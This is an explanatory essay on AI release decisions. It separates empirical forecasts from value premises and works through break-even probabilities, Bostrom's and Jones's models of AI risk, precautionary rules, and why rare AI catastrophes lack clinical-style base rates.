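# Separating empirical predictions from value judgements in decisions to release AI systems

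## The two kinds of premise in a release decision

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make an AI system available outside the organisation that built it, and in what form. The reasons people give for and against a release rest on two kinds of premise. Empirical premises are claims about what is or will be the case, such as "Criminals will use this model to write better malware", which evidence could in principle support or refute. Value premises are claims about what matters, how much it matters, or what one party may do to another, such as "A company may not expose strangers to a danger they never agreed to". A forecast alone cannot settle these. In practice people mix the two kinds, which makes it hard for them to find out what they disagree about. If someone objects to a release because of a value premise, a better forecast will not change their mind.

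### What a developer can choose, and what it can take back

The core of a modern AI system is a model, and the core of the model is its weights, a very large file of numbers set during training. The forms of release differ mainly in who holds that file.

A developer can keep a model to itself and still use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. The developer can also give access to selected users, or offer the model to the public as a service, where users send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides this last option into access through an app, access through a programming interface (API) that other software can call, and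 an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for their own purposes. Or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek with R1. A fully open release adds the training data and code.

The developer of a hosted model can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release that goes wrong. For this reason *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few chosen deployers, while the developer can still update or shut down every running copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. Users can remove the safeguards by further training and share the altered copy, and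 a fix reaches only those who install it.

The line between reversible and irreversible release is not clean. A developer can switch off a service, but it cannot undo an attack that someone planned with the service last week. The model's weights can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI began the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a hosted version, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. So a developer that picks a reversible form of release is also predicting that its own security will hold.

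### Risk, probability and expected value

"Risk" has several technical senses. The most useful one for release decisions is the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes from international standards. This definition leaves out benefits, which someone weighs later when deciding how much risk to accept. Zero risk is not possible. In the paper's example, a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help.

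Likelihood is usually expressed as a probability from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A probability can describe an objective chance, like that of a fair die landing on six, or someone's degree of confidence. For a new AI model it is mostly the second, since nobody has observed enough similar releases to measure how often they end in disaster. Decision theorists call decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes that, strictly speaking, almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty. People who treat the probabilities as known are therefore choosing to simplify.

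The expected value of an option is the sum of the sizes of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a developer is considering releasing a model to the public. Over the next year, the release would create a 1% chance of an attack that would injure 200 people and would not otherwise happen. It would also create a 50% chance that hospitals use the model to prevent injuries to 10 patients. The expected number of injuries is 0.01 × 200 = 2 caused and 0.5 × 10 = 5 prevented, so the release prevents a net three injuries in expectation.

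No actual year will match those averages. Most likely there is no attack, and the hospitals spare either ten patients or none. A release certain to injure two people every year would have the same expected harm as the 1% chance of injuring 200. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff noted in *Risk* (1989), a guide to public controversies over hazards, that such averages equate a technology that has a steady annual toll with one that is usually benign and very occasionally catastrophic. Some people think that is right and others think it is a serious mistake, and more data about the technology would not resolve their disagreement.

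### The argument written out

With these pieces the case for release can go into standard form, which just means numbering every premise and leaving none to the reader's goodwill:

1. Releasing the model adds a 1% chance of an attack that injures 200 people.
2. Releasing the model adds a 50% chance of sparing 10 people an injury.
3. An injury caused counts exactly as much as an injury prevented, and nothing else bears on the choice.
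4. The developer ought to take whichever option has the higher expected value.
5. Therefore the developer ought to release the model.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, although there is a separate, long-running dispute about whether anyone can estimate such numbers without relying on values. Premise 3 is a value premise. Premise 4 is the decision rule, which turns predictions and values into a verdict. It also belongs with the values, although it sounds technical. No test of any model could show it to be false. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues say that the type of criterion an organisation chooses for accepting risk may reflect a particular ethical viewpoint, and that the people choosing rarely say which.

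Three people who each change a different premise would all withhold the model. The first holds that causing an injury is three times as bad as failing to prevent one, and so weighs 6 against 5. The second keeps premise 3 but replaces premise 4 with a fixed limit, such as never running more than a 0.5% chance of injuring a hundred people or more, and would withhold the model however many patients the hospitals could help. The third accepts premises 3 and 4 but puts the chance of an attack at 3%, above the break-even probability (2.5% on these figures) at which releasing and withholding are equally good. All three would sign the same open letter against release, but evidence that the true chance is 1% would change only the third person's mind.

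Ordinary risk management already makes this division. In the international standards that Ziosi and colleagues follow, risk analysis estimates consequences and likelihood, and risk evaluation then compares those estimates with criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. An organisation is supposed to set the criteria at the planning stage. Risk analysis produces premises 1 and 2, but it cannot produce premises 3 and 4.

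### Why there is always a value premise

Most arguments people make about release are much shorter than five lines. "This model would help amateurs make pathogens, so the company should not release it" has one premise, and it is empirical. The argument must be missing a premise, for a reason that goes back to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality start with statements joined by "is" and then switch, without notice, to "ought". It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that the "ought" statements could be deduced from the "is" statements.

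Scholars still disagree about what Hume meant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* sets out several incompatible readings. The plainest one is enough for a release argument. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), reads Hume as making a point about logic, that the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain anything that was not in the premises. Without premises 3 and 4 above, only two statements about injuries remain, and a person can accept both and still refuse to release the system without making a logical error.

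In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior gave an apparent counterexample to Hume's principle that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is". From "tea-drinking is common in England" it validly follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But any other sentence could replace the "ought" clause, and the inference would still be valid. The philosopher Gillian Russell has since proved a repaired version of the principle that Prior's examples do not refute, as Pigden (2025) explains in a review of her *Barriers to Entailment*. A release decision cannot be derived from benchmark scores this way.

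The principle implies only that a value premise needs to be stated and defended separately. It does not make values a matter of taste. As Pigden points out, claims about the future cannot be deduced from claims about the past either, yet nobody concludes that claims about the future are neither true nor false.

Often the missing premise is easy to supply and hardly anyone would contest it, such as the premise that mass poisoning is bad. In other cases the conclusion depends heavily on it. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should set the capability levels that trigger extra scrutiny more conservatively for open-weight models, because it loses its controls once the weights are out. The loss of control is a fact, but the recommendation also requires a judgement about how much benefit it is worth giving up to keep the power to change one's mind, and reasonable people differ on that. They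 also list the benefits of openness at length and then state that these do not by themselves determine whether to release any particular model.

A premise can also be part of a word's meaning. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is valid only because of what "bachelor" means, and Pigden shows how to make this explicit by adding the definition as a premise. "The model is dangerous, so the company should keep it back" needs the same treatment. If "dangerous" means "able to cause injuries", the argument needs a separate value premise, since kitchen knives can also cause injuries. If it means "riskier than anyone ought to tolerate", the word already includes the value premise.

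### A working test

A simple test shows which kinds of premise a decision depends on, without relying on the word "ought". If two people could agree on what will happen under each option, and with what probability, and still disagree about the release, the decision depends on a value premise. If they could share the same values, including the decision rule, and still disagree because their forecasts differ, the decision depends on an empirical premise. The decision in the hospital example depends on both.

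Two people who agree that the chance of an attack is 1% may still disagree about release because their other forecasts differ. One may expect hospitals to use the model while the other does not, or one may believe a rival will release something similar next month anyway. Their disagreement shows a difference in values only if they agree on these forecasts too. Similarly, two people who both "put safety first" may give it quite different weights, so their disagreement may still be partly about values.

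The test also works on single sentences, by asking whether two people with identical forecasts could disagree about whether the sentence is true. This is useful because it is hard to tell from the wording whether some of the most common sentences in release debates are predictions or value judgements.

Calling a model safe involves a value judgement as well as an estimate of risk. William Lowrance argued in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) that a claim of safety is not a measurement. Harold Davis summarised the point in *Public safety* (1976), an editorial in *Physics Today*. He wrote that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and so whether the thing is safe. The UN civil aviation body's definition, as reproduced by Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, similarly describes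 safety as a state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". "Safe" and "worth the risk" are not quite synonyms, since a patient with no other hope may sensibly accept an operation that no surgeon would call safe. But calling something safe still requires deciding how much chance of loss is too much, and two people who both put the chance of an attack at 1% can disagree about that.

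"The public would not accept this" can cause the opposite confusion, because it is a prediction phrased in value words. A survey could refute it. Fischhoff describes two ways of finding out what people value, asking them and watching what they do, and warns that the questions have to be precise. A thoughtful person asked "is your job too risky?" will want to know what the alternatives are. Even if a good survey shows that the public objects, two people can accept that result and still disagree about whether it should stop the release, because one thinks public consent is required and the other thinks the public is misinformed. Reaching a verdict from the prediction also requires a premise about whose acceptance counts.

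The statement "the benefits outweigh the risks" contains both a prediction and a value judgement. Google's AI principles of 2018 promised that, where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only where it believed the "benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues read this as a very vague risk threshold. To apply it, someone has to forecast the size of the benefits and harms, decide how to weigh, say, faster programming against stolen bank details, and decide how much "substantially" is. Fischhoff observed that cost-benefit analysts seldom remind their readers that they are adding up totals, which don't show who gains and who loses. A person can accept that the total is positive and still object that the benefits and risks fall on different people.

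The last case is the hardest to notice because it tends to appear in the definitions section. A forecast that "the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%" is empirical only once someone has defined a catastrophe. That definition is a choice, and it changed before California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee described a bill that defined "catastrophic risk" using a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The committee's California Assembly analysis that September gave the number of people as 50, which is also the number in the enacted law, according to Mayer Brown (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption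 Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026) confirms that an amendment later adopted California's definition.

An incident that seriously injures 80 people is a catastrophe under California's September wording but not under the July wording. The September wording also puts serious injury to 51 people in the same class as the loss of a billion dollars of property, which is a judgement that the two harms are comparable.

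Units of measurement raise the same difficulty. In Fischhoff's example, American coal mining had become much less deadly per ton of coal over three decades but slightly more deadly per miner, because each miner was producing more. Both figures were correct. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to look at the first, and a union leader at the second. Similarly, an AI company's harmful incidents could fall per million conversations while rising per year, and the company would have to choose which measure to call the risk.

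## How probabilities and values combine into a verdict

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before doctors should treat a patient who may not have it. The same reasoning gives a rule for releasing an AI system. The rule turns a forecast and a ratio of gains to losses into a verdict, and it shows when a disagreement over the forecast does not change the verdict.

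### The treatment threshold

A patient has a disease with probability p. Treating a patient who has it brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing, and treating a patient who doesn't have it does harm H. The expected benefit of treatment is therefore p × B, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. These are equal when p = H/(B + H), the treatment threshold. The doctor should treat if p is above this threshold.

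*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, a paper on tools that predict disease, gives an example with a loss of 95 if a disease goes undetected, 15 if the doctor finds and treats it, 5 for an unneeded intervention, and 0 for leaving a healthy patient alone. So B is 95 − 15 = 80, H is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. A doctor who accepts these losses should treat someone who is 90% likely to be healthy, because the remaining 10% chance of disease is above the threshold. The threshold depends only on the losses, so a better prediction of who is ill would not change it.

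Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of testing first, deriving two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold, treats at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and runs the test in between. A test has its own risks and errors, so it is worth running only if the result could change what the doctor does.

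### The same rule for a release

For a release, count withholding the system as zero. If all goes well, release brings a benefit B. If it goes badly, release brings a loss L. With p as the probability of harm, the expected value of releasing is (1 − p) × B − p × L, which is above zero when

p < B/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Here p is the chance of harm, so a high p favours holding back, whereas in the clinic p is the chance of disease and a high p favours acting. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so a developer has to judge how many times larger the loss is than the gain, but doesn't have to put a price on a life.

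L is the net loss in the bad case, meaning the harm minus any benefit that occurs anyway. In the hospital example, release is expected to prevent 5 injuries whether or not the attack happens, so B is 5 and L is 200 − 5 = 195. The formula then gives 5/200, or 2.5%, as before.

Suppose two forecasters study the same model. One puts the probability of harm at 0.2% and the other at 5%, which is 25 times as high. The table shows the expected value of release under each estimate, in units of B.

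| Size of the loss | Break-even probability | Expected value if p = 0.2% | Expected value if p = 5% | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 9 × B | 10% | +0.98 | +0.50 | Both release |
| L = 99 × B | 1% | +0.80 | −4.00 | They split |
| L = 999 × B | 0.1% | −1.00 | −49.00 | Both withhold |

The choice of forecast changes the verdict only in the middle row. More generally, these two forecasters will disagree about release only if the loss is between 19 and 499 times the benefit. Outside that range, resolving their disagreement about p would not change the developer's decision.

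L/B contains predictions as well as value judgements, because L depends on both how many people a bad outcome would hurt and how much each injury counts. In the hospital example, the objector who counts each caused injury three times has a break-even probability of about 0.8% instead of 2.5%. So does a person who counts every injury once but expects the attack to injure 600 people. Both would give the same answer to "How many times worse is the bad outcome?", but for unrelated reasons.

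Pauker and Kassirer's point about tests also applies here. Suppose the first forecaster would raise p from 0.2% to 2% if the model failed a safety evaluation. That result would stop the release if L = 99 × B, but not if L = 9 × B. In the second case, if no result could raise the forecast above 2%, the evaluation has no bearing on this decision. This reasoning takes p as given, and whether anyone can know p for a new AI model is a separate problem.

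### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this sort of reasoning to the question of when humanity should launch superintelligence, roughly an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Other writers had compared the launch to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation still has a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing.

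His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have on average 40 years left. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which works out at some 1,400 years of remaining life. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

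(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence could add only 20 years, making 60, the limit would be 33%.

Both figures are break-even probabilities of the kind above. With 1,400 years at stake, B is the 1,360 years gained and L is the 40 years lost, so the break-even probability is 1,360/1,400, or 97.1%. With 60 years, B is 20 and L is still 40, so it is 20/60, or 33.3%. The limits are so high because Bostrom counts everyone's death as a loss of 40 years per person. In the 1,400-year case, that makes the catastrophe about a thirty-fourth the size of the benefit, whereas people who worry about extinction usually consider it many times larger than the benefit.

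The general version allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀). If later life is twice as good, the 33% limit doubles to 67%, but the 97% limit only rises to 98.6%.

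### What waiting does to the answer

Hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence, and in his later models Bostrom examines how long to wait. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime.

If launching now carries a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and launching now would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points. The gain and loss are roughly equal, and Bostrom's best delay is 8 months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's wait removes 5 points of risk and the loss from deaths is only about 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile, and the best delay in his table is 9.4 years.

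Under this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. If risk falls by 10% a year, that limit is about 19%. The same values gave a limit of 97% when the only alternative was never launching. The limit is lower here because it is also possible to launch next year, more safely. Quoting 97% as the risk that Bostrom's values permit leaves out this option.

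Bostrom then varies the values, first by discounting, which means counting a year of life for less the later it comes, purely because it is later. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count as about 33 years lived now, and 40 years count as about 18, so the limit in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%. He also tries doubling the quality of life after launch, and adding a mild aversion to gambling with one's lifespan, at a strength taken from health economics research. The next table gives his best launch dates when the risk today is 50%.

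| Values | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Now | Now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discounting | Never | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discounting, later life twice as good | Now | Now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with aversion to gambling | Now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

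If safety research halves the risk every year, all four sets of values lead to a wait of three or four years, so it barely matters which one a person holds. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, the same values lead to either releasing now or never releasing. How much these differences in values affect the decision therefore depends on a forecast of how fast safety research will progress, which is a separate question from how large the risk is today.

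Two more of his models bear on ordinary releases. In one, safety research speeds up for a while once developers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the other, the decision-maker doesn't know the risk and starts with equal confidence in seven levels from 1% to 99%. Tests arrive as safety work proceeds, and a system fails each one with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests are poor, since a system with a 20% risk passes four out of five on average, but the best policy is still to launch early after a run of passes and later after failures.

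### Who counts, and how much

Bostrom's main value premise is that only people who already exist count, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective also counts future generations whose existence depends on the choice. He also assumes that the best option is the one with the highest expected total of quality-adjusted life years. It follows that a death caused by the launch counts the same as a death from old age that the launch would have prevented.

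Bostrom also considers other ways of weighing outcomes. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The view that a life is complete at about seventy, so that further years add little, favours a much later launch. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people undervalue extra years because old age is currently so unpleasant.

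The empirical premises are just as contestable. The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that everyone gets the long life, that failure means death and nothing worse, and that no other route to long life is likely soon. In the paper's online discussion, one reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got their 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, and the limit would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. Another reader thought a near miss was more likely to lead to permanent servitude than to extinction, which would make L much larger than 40 years. Others brought up longevity medicine and freezing bodies for later revival, and Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer.

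The sharpest objection in that discussion starts from one of his footnotes, which allows x to mean the expected fraction of the population that dies. Under that reading, a deal could kill 97% of people for certain and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the formula ranks the deal above doing nothing, just as it does a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the deal monstrous. But the reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the deal at least leaves survivors who can have descendants.

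Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could badly mislead people. His own table of these limits, however, is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He pointed to the later models, which include more considerations. He also said there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes score the same, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. The critic answered that the later models have the same flaw at lower percentages.

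Bostrom's reply about killing is a good one, but it implies that something other than totals matters, because it holds that the difference between killing people and letting a technology proceed can matter even when the totals are equal. Someone who thinks that launching superintelligence at 50% risk is more like killing people than like letting a technology proceed can use the same reply against the launch.

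The other main objection is that existing people care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, mentioned that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!* and doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Both objections are compatible with a person-affecting view. If such a view respects what living people want, it would give future generations some weight because many living people care about them.

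Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view as his considered position. He was working out what one component of a plausible ethics implies, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He expects concern for grandchildren, which favours delay, to be roughly cancelled by concern for grandparents, which favours speed. He thinks the wish for humanity to continue belongs in an impersonal analysis, which he has left for later. He also claimed that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That may well be true, but his critics need only the much weaker claim that people care somewhat about humanity continuing.

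One reader rebuilt the model to see how much difference "somewhat" makes, and found a typing error in the paper's main table. With a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year, the 8-month wait gives 1,120 years of life expectancy. If people would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk of extinction would then be about 6% instead of 19%. Immediate launch was no longer the recommendation in any of the table's cases. The method is crude because it fixes the size of the sacrifice in advance without considering how much waiting reduces the risk, and where safety research makes no progress, waiting doesn't reduce it at all.

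On a full impersonal view, humanity's survival is what matters, so the harm from waiting is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, not the yearly death rate. Suppose this risk is 0.1% and a successful launch would remove it. With the same forecasts for AI risk and safety progress that gave a wait of 8 months, replacing 2.5% with 0.1% in the formula gives a wait of 29 years, by which time the AI risk has fallen to about 1%.

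### Money against extinction

Bostrom's limits are high partly because he measures the benefit in years of life. In the economist Charles Jones's models, the benefit is mainly money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones first asks how long society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a small chance each year of ending the human race.

Americans act as though a year of life were worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for a year gains 10% of a year's consumption and risks a loss worth six years' consumption. The AI is therefore worth starting only if the yearly chance of extinction is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Jones tries 1% and 2%, which he says are made up. At 2%, which is above that threshold, society should switch the AI off immediately.

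At a 1% annual risk of extinction, how long society should run the AI depends on γ (gamma), the number economists use for how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same as the last, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ = 2, extra consumption loses value much faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction.

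In Jones's other model, the risk comes all at once, and society should accept it if it is below 1 − (welfare without the AI)/(welfare with the AI), which is the break-even formula again. The formula gives the following limits.

| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
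| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth would not justify a one-in-ten chance of extinction, because there is a limit to how much a person can benefit from consumption. The model puts no such limit on the benefit of longer life. If AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises back above one in four. The permissive results in Bostrom and Jones therefore rest on the same premise, that extra years keep their value in a way that extra money does not. Studies of what people choose can estimate γ, but they cannot determine whether a society should gamble with everyone's lives according to the average person's attitude to money.

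Jones does count future generations, and in his results caring about them does not always favour caution. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, then with γ = 2, discounting the future less cuts the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves death rates, discounting the future less raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. The second result depends on adding up welfare across everyone who will ever live. Someone who values human survival in itself, beyond the lives it contains, would not accept that sum.

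Jones notes that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, and he says this could lower the limits. He also leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI, which Houlden's 2024 extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing, and the corrected code shows that some pause is best under certain settings.

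### Values that are not weights

So far every value has entered as a weight that makes B or L larger or smaller, but other values work differently. To see the difference, suppose the loss is 99 times the benefit, which makes the break-even probability of harm 1%. The forecaster still puts that probability at 0.2%, so on expected value the developer should release.

Someone who believes strangers have a right not to face a serious danger they never agreed to would withhold the model, even if the benefit were a thousand times larger and the break-even probability rose to 91%. A useful way to recognise such a value in an argument is to ask how large the benefit would have to be to change the person's mind. If no benefit would be large enough, no ratio of L to B describes what the person believes. Rights can also favour release, as when a researcher claims a right to publish regardless of the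 balance of harms.

A right against all risk would forbid driving, so anyone who defends a right against risk has to say how much risk violates it. A threshold of 0.1% would rule out releasing the model, while a threshold of 0.5% would allow it. Consent could also lift the restriction, and Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

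Aversion to risk takes two forms, and only one fits the formula. In Jones's models and in the last row of Bostrom's table, people dislike gambles because each further dollar or year is worth less to them than the one before. This changes the sizes of B and L, but the decision-maker still maximises expected value. A person can also dislike the gamble itself. For example, someone might withhold the model because they give a 0.2% chance of the worst outcome as much influence on the decision as expected value would give a 2% chance. This attitude can be mistaken for a more pessimistic forecast. Asking how many of a thousand such releases would end badly helps to tell them apart, because this person would answer "two", just as an expected-value maximiser with the same 0.2% estimate would.

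Precautionary rules vary in strength. The strictest, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of release is a disaster and the worst result of withholding is a missed benefit, maximin forbids release whether the probability of disaster is 0.2% or 0.0002%. But if withholding could also end in disaster, for instance because a pandemic arrives that the model would have helped to stop, the worst outcomes may be equally bad, and maximin then gives no guidance. Bostrom's surgery comparison makes the same point, which is a stronger objection to maximin than to any other rule.

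A milder rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must withhold the model until there is good evidence that the risk is below the limit. Suppose the best estimate, p, is 0.2%, but the evidence is thin and anything from 0.01% to 3% is plausible. The top of that range is above the 1% break-even point, so the developer has to wait. More testing might leave p at 0.2% but narrow the range to between 0.1% and 0.5%, and the developer could then release the model.

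## Why AI risk has no clinical-style base rate

A break-even probability is useful only when compared with an estimate of the real probability of harm. In medicine, that estimate often comes from a base rate, the observed frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. For example, five American states publish patient death rates for individual heart surgeons. Across the 614 surgeons listed, the average death rate within 30 days of a bypass operation was 1.68%, adjusted for how ill the patients were, according to *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*. AI developers have no such base rate for catastrophes caused by releasing a model.

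### What a surgeon's figure rests on

A death rate like this has to be calculated from many similar operations. *The contribution of the anaesthetist to risk‐adjusted mortality after cardiac surgery* (Papachristofi, Sharples and colleagues, 2015) used about 110,000 heart operations from ten British centres over ten years to examine whether the anaesthetist affects a patient's chance of survival. Someone also has to count both the operations and the deaths. National registries do this, and the main American one covers about 95% of heart surgery programmes (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 2026). The outcome is also known soon, since registries typically count a death if it happens during the same hospital stay or within 30 days of surgery.

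Drug trials add a comparison group. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 studies in which Bayer gave healthy men repeated doses of a new drug for the first time. Of the 370 men who took a drug, 62% had at least one adverse event, most commonly a headache, compared with 49% of the 126 men who took a placebo. Without the placebo group, the researchers could have blamed the drugs for many headaches they didn't cause.

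A surgeon's mistake harms the patient being operated on and leaves the next patient's chances largely unchanged. This limits the worst case and makes each operation close to an independent trial.

Even with all of this, counting fails when deaths are rare. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, checked whether published death rates for British surgeons were enough to identify a bad one. About 3% of patients die within 90 days of surgery for colon cancer, and the median surgeon had reported 55 such operations over three years. At that number, a surgeon whose true death rate was 9% would have only about a 20% chance of showing up as abnormal. In thyroid surgery, where 0.08% of patients die, a surgeon is unlikely to operate often enough in a career to reveal a death rate five times the average. Harrison and colleagues recommend judging individual surgeons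 by common outcomes and looking for rare ones across a whole hospital.

### Which of these an AI release has

Some harms from AI are frequent and small, and a developer can count them almost as well as a hospital counts deaths. To estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a company can pay doctors to read a random sample of 10,000 conversations, then do the same for last year's model. The company knows the denominator, the doctors can spot bad advice immediately, and the older model provides a comparison. The company loses most of these advantages if it publishes the model's weights, because it can't see what people do with their copies.

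Almost none of what makes clinical base rates possible applies to rare AI catastrophes. Developers release a new model because it differs from the last one, usually by being more capable, so past cases differ from the new one in the respect that matters most. The choice of denominator is unclear, since one could count releases, users or months of availability. An attacker might act years after getting help from a model, and investigators might never learn that a model was involved. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had withheld the model, although trials that give some people a model and others only a search engine provide a comparison for single tasks. The harm would also fall on bystanders, possibly on everyone at once, so a million users can't be treated as a million separate trials if one of them can start a pandemic.

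### What a clean record is worth

People often point out that developers have released many models and no catastrophe has followed. In medicine, the rule of three applies to this kind of evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if an event occurred in none of *n* trial participants, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than about 30.

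The rule estimates how high the risk could be before a clean record would be surprising. If each trial carries a probability *p* of harm, the chance of *n* harmless trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 100 and *p* = 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so a higher risk would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. In the Bayer studies, none of the 370 men who took a drug had a serious event that the investigators attributed to it, so the rule puts the upper bound on the risk at 3/370, or about 0.8%. Jung and colleagues say they studied too few people to reveal unlikely side effects.

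By the same arithmetic, 100 uneventful releases of AI models put an upper bound of about 3% on the risk of catastrophe per release. If a developer's break-even probability is 1%, this record is consistent with a risk three times that high. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 uneventful releases, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

Even the 3% holds only if the releases are independent and alike. Suppose 95 of the 100 models were too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. Then there were only five real trials, and five trials without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of up to 45%. If the next model is more capable than all its predecessors, there may have been no real trials.

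After 100 uneventful releases, 3% is an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate of it, and the risk may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators expect companies to use the rule of three, which gives this limit, but warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and for how long. A release counts as uneventful if nobody noticed anything, and for many releases nobody has looked very hard.

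### How medicine copes with a new drug

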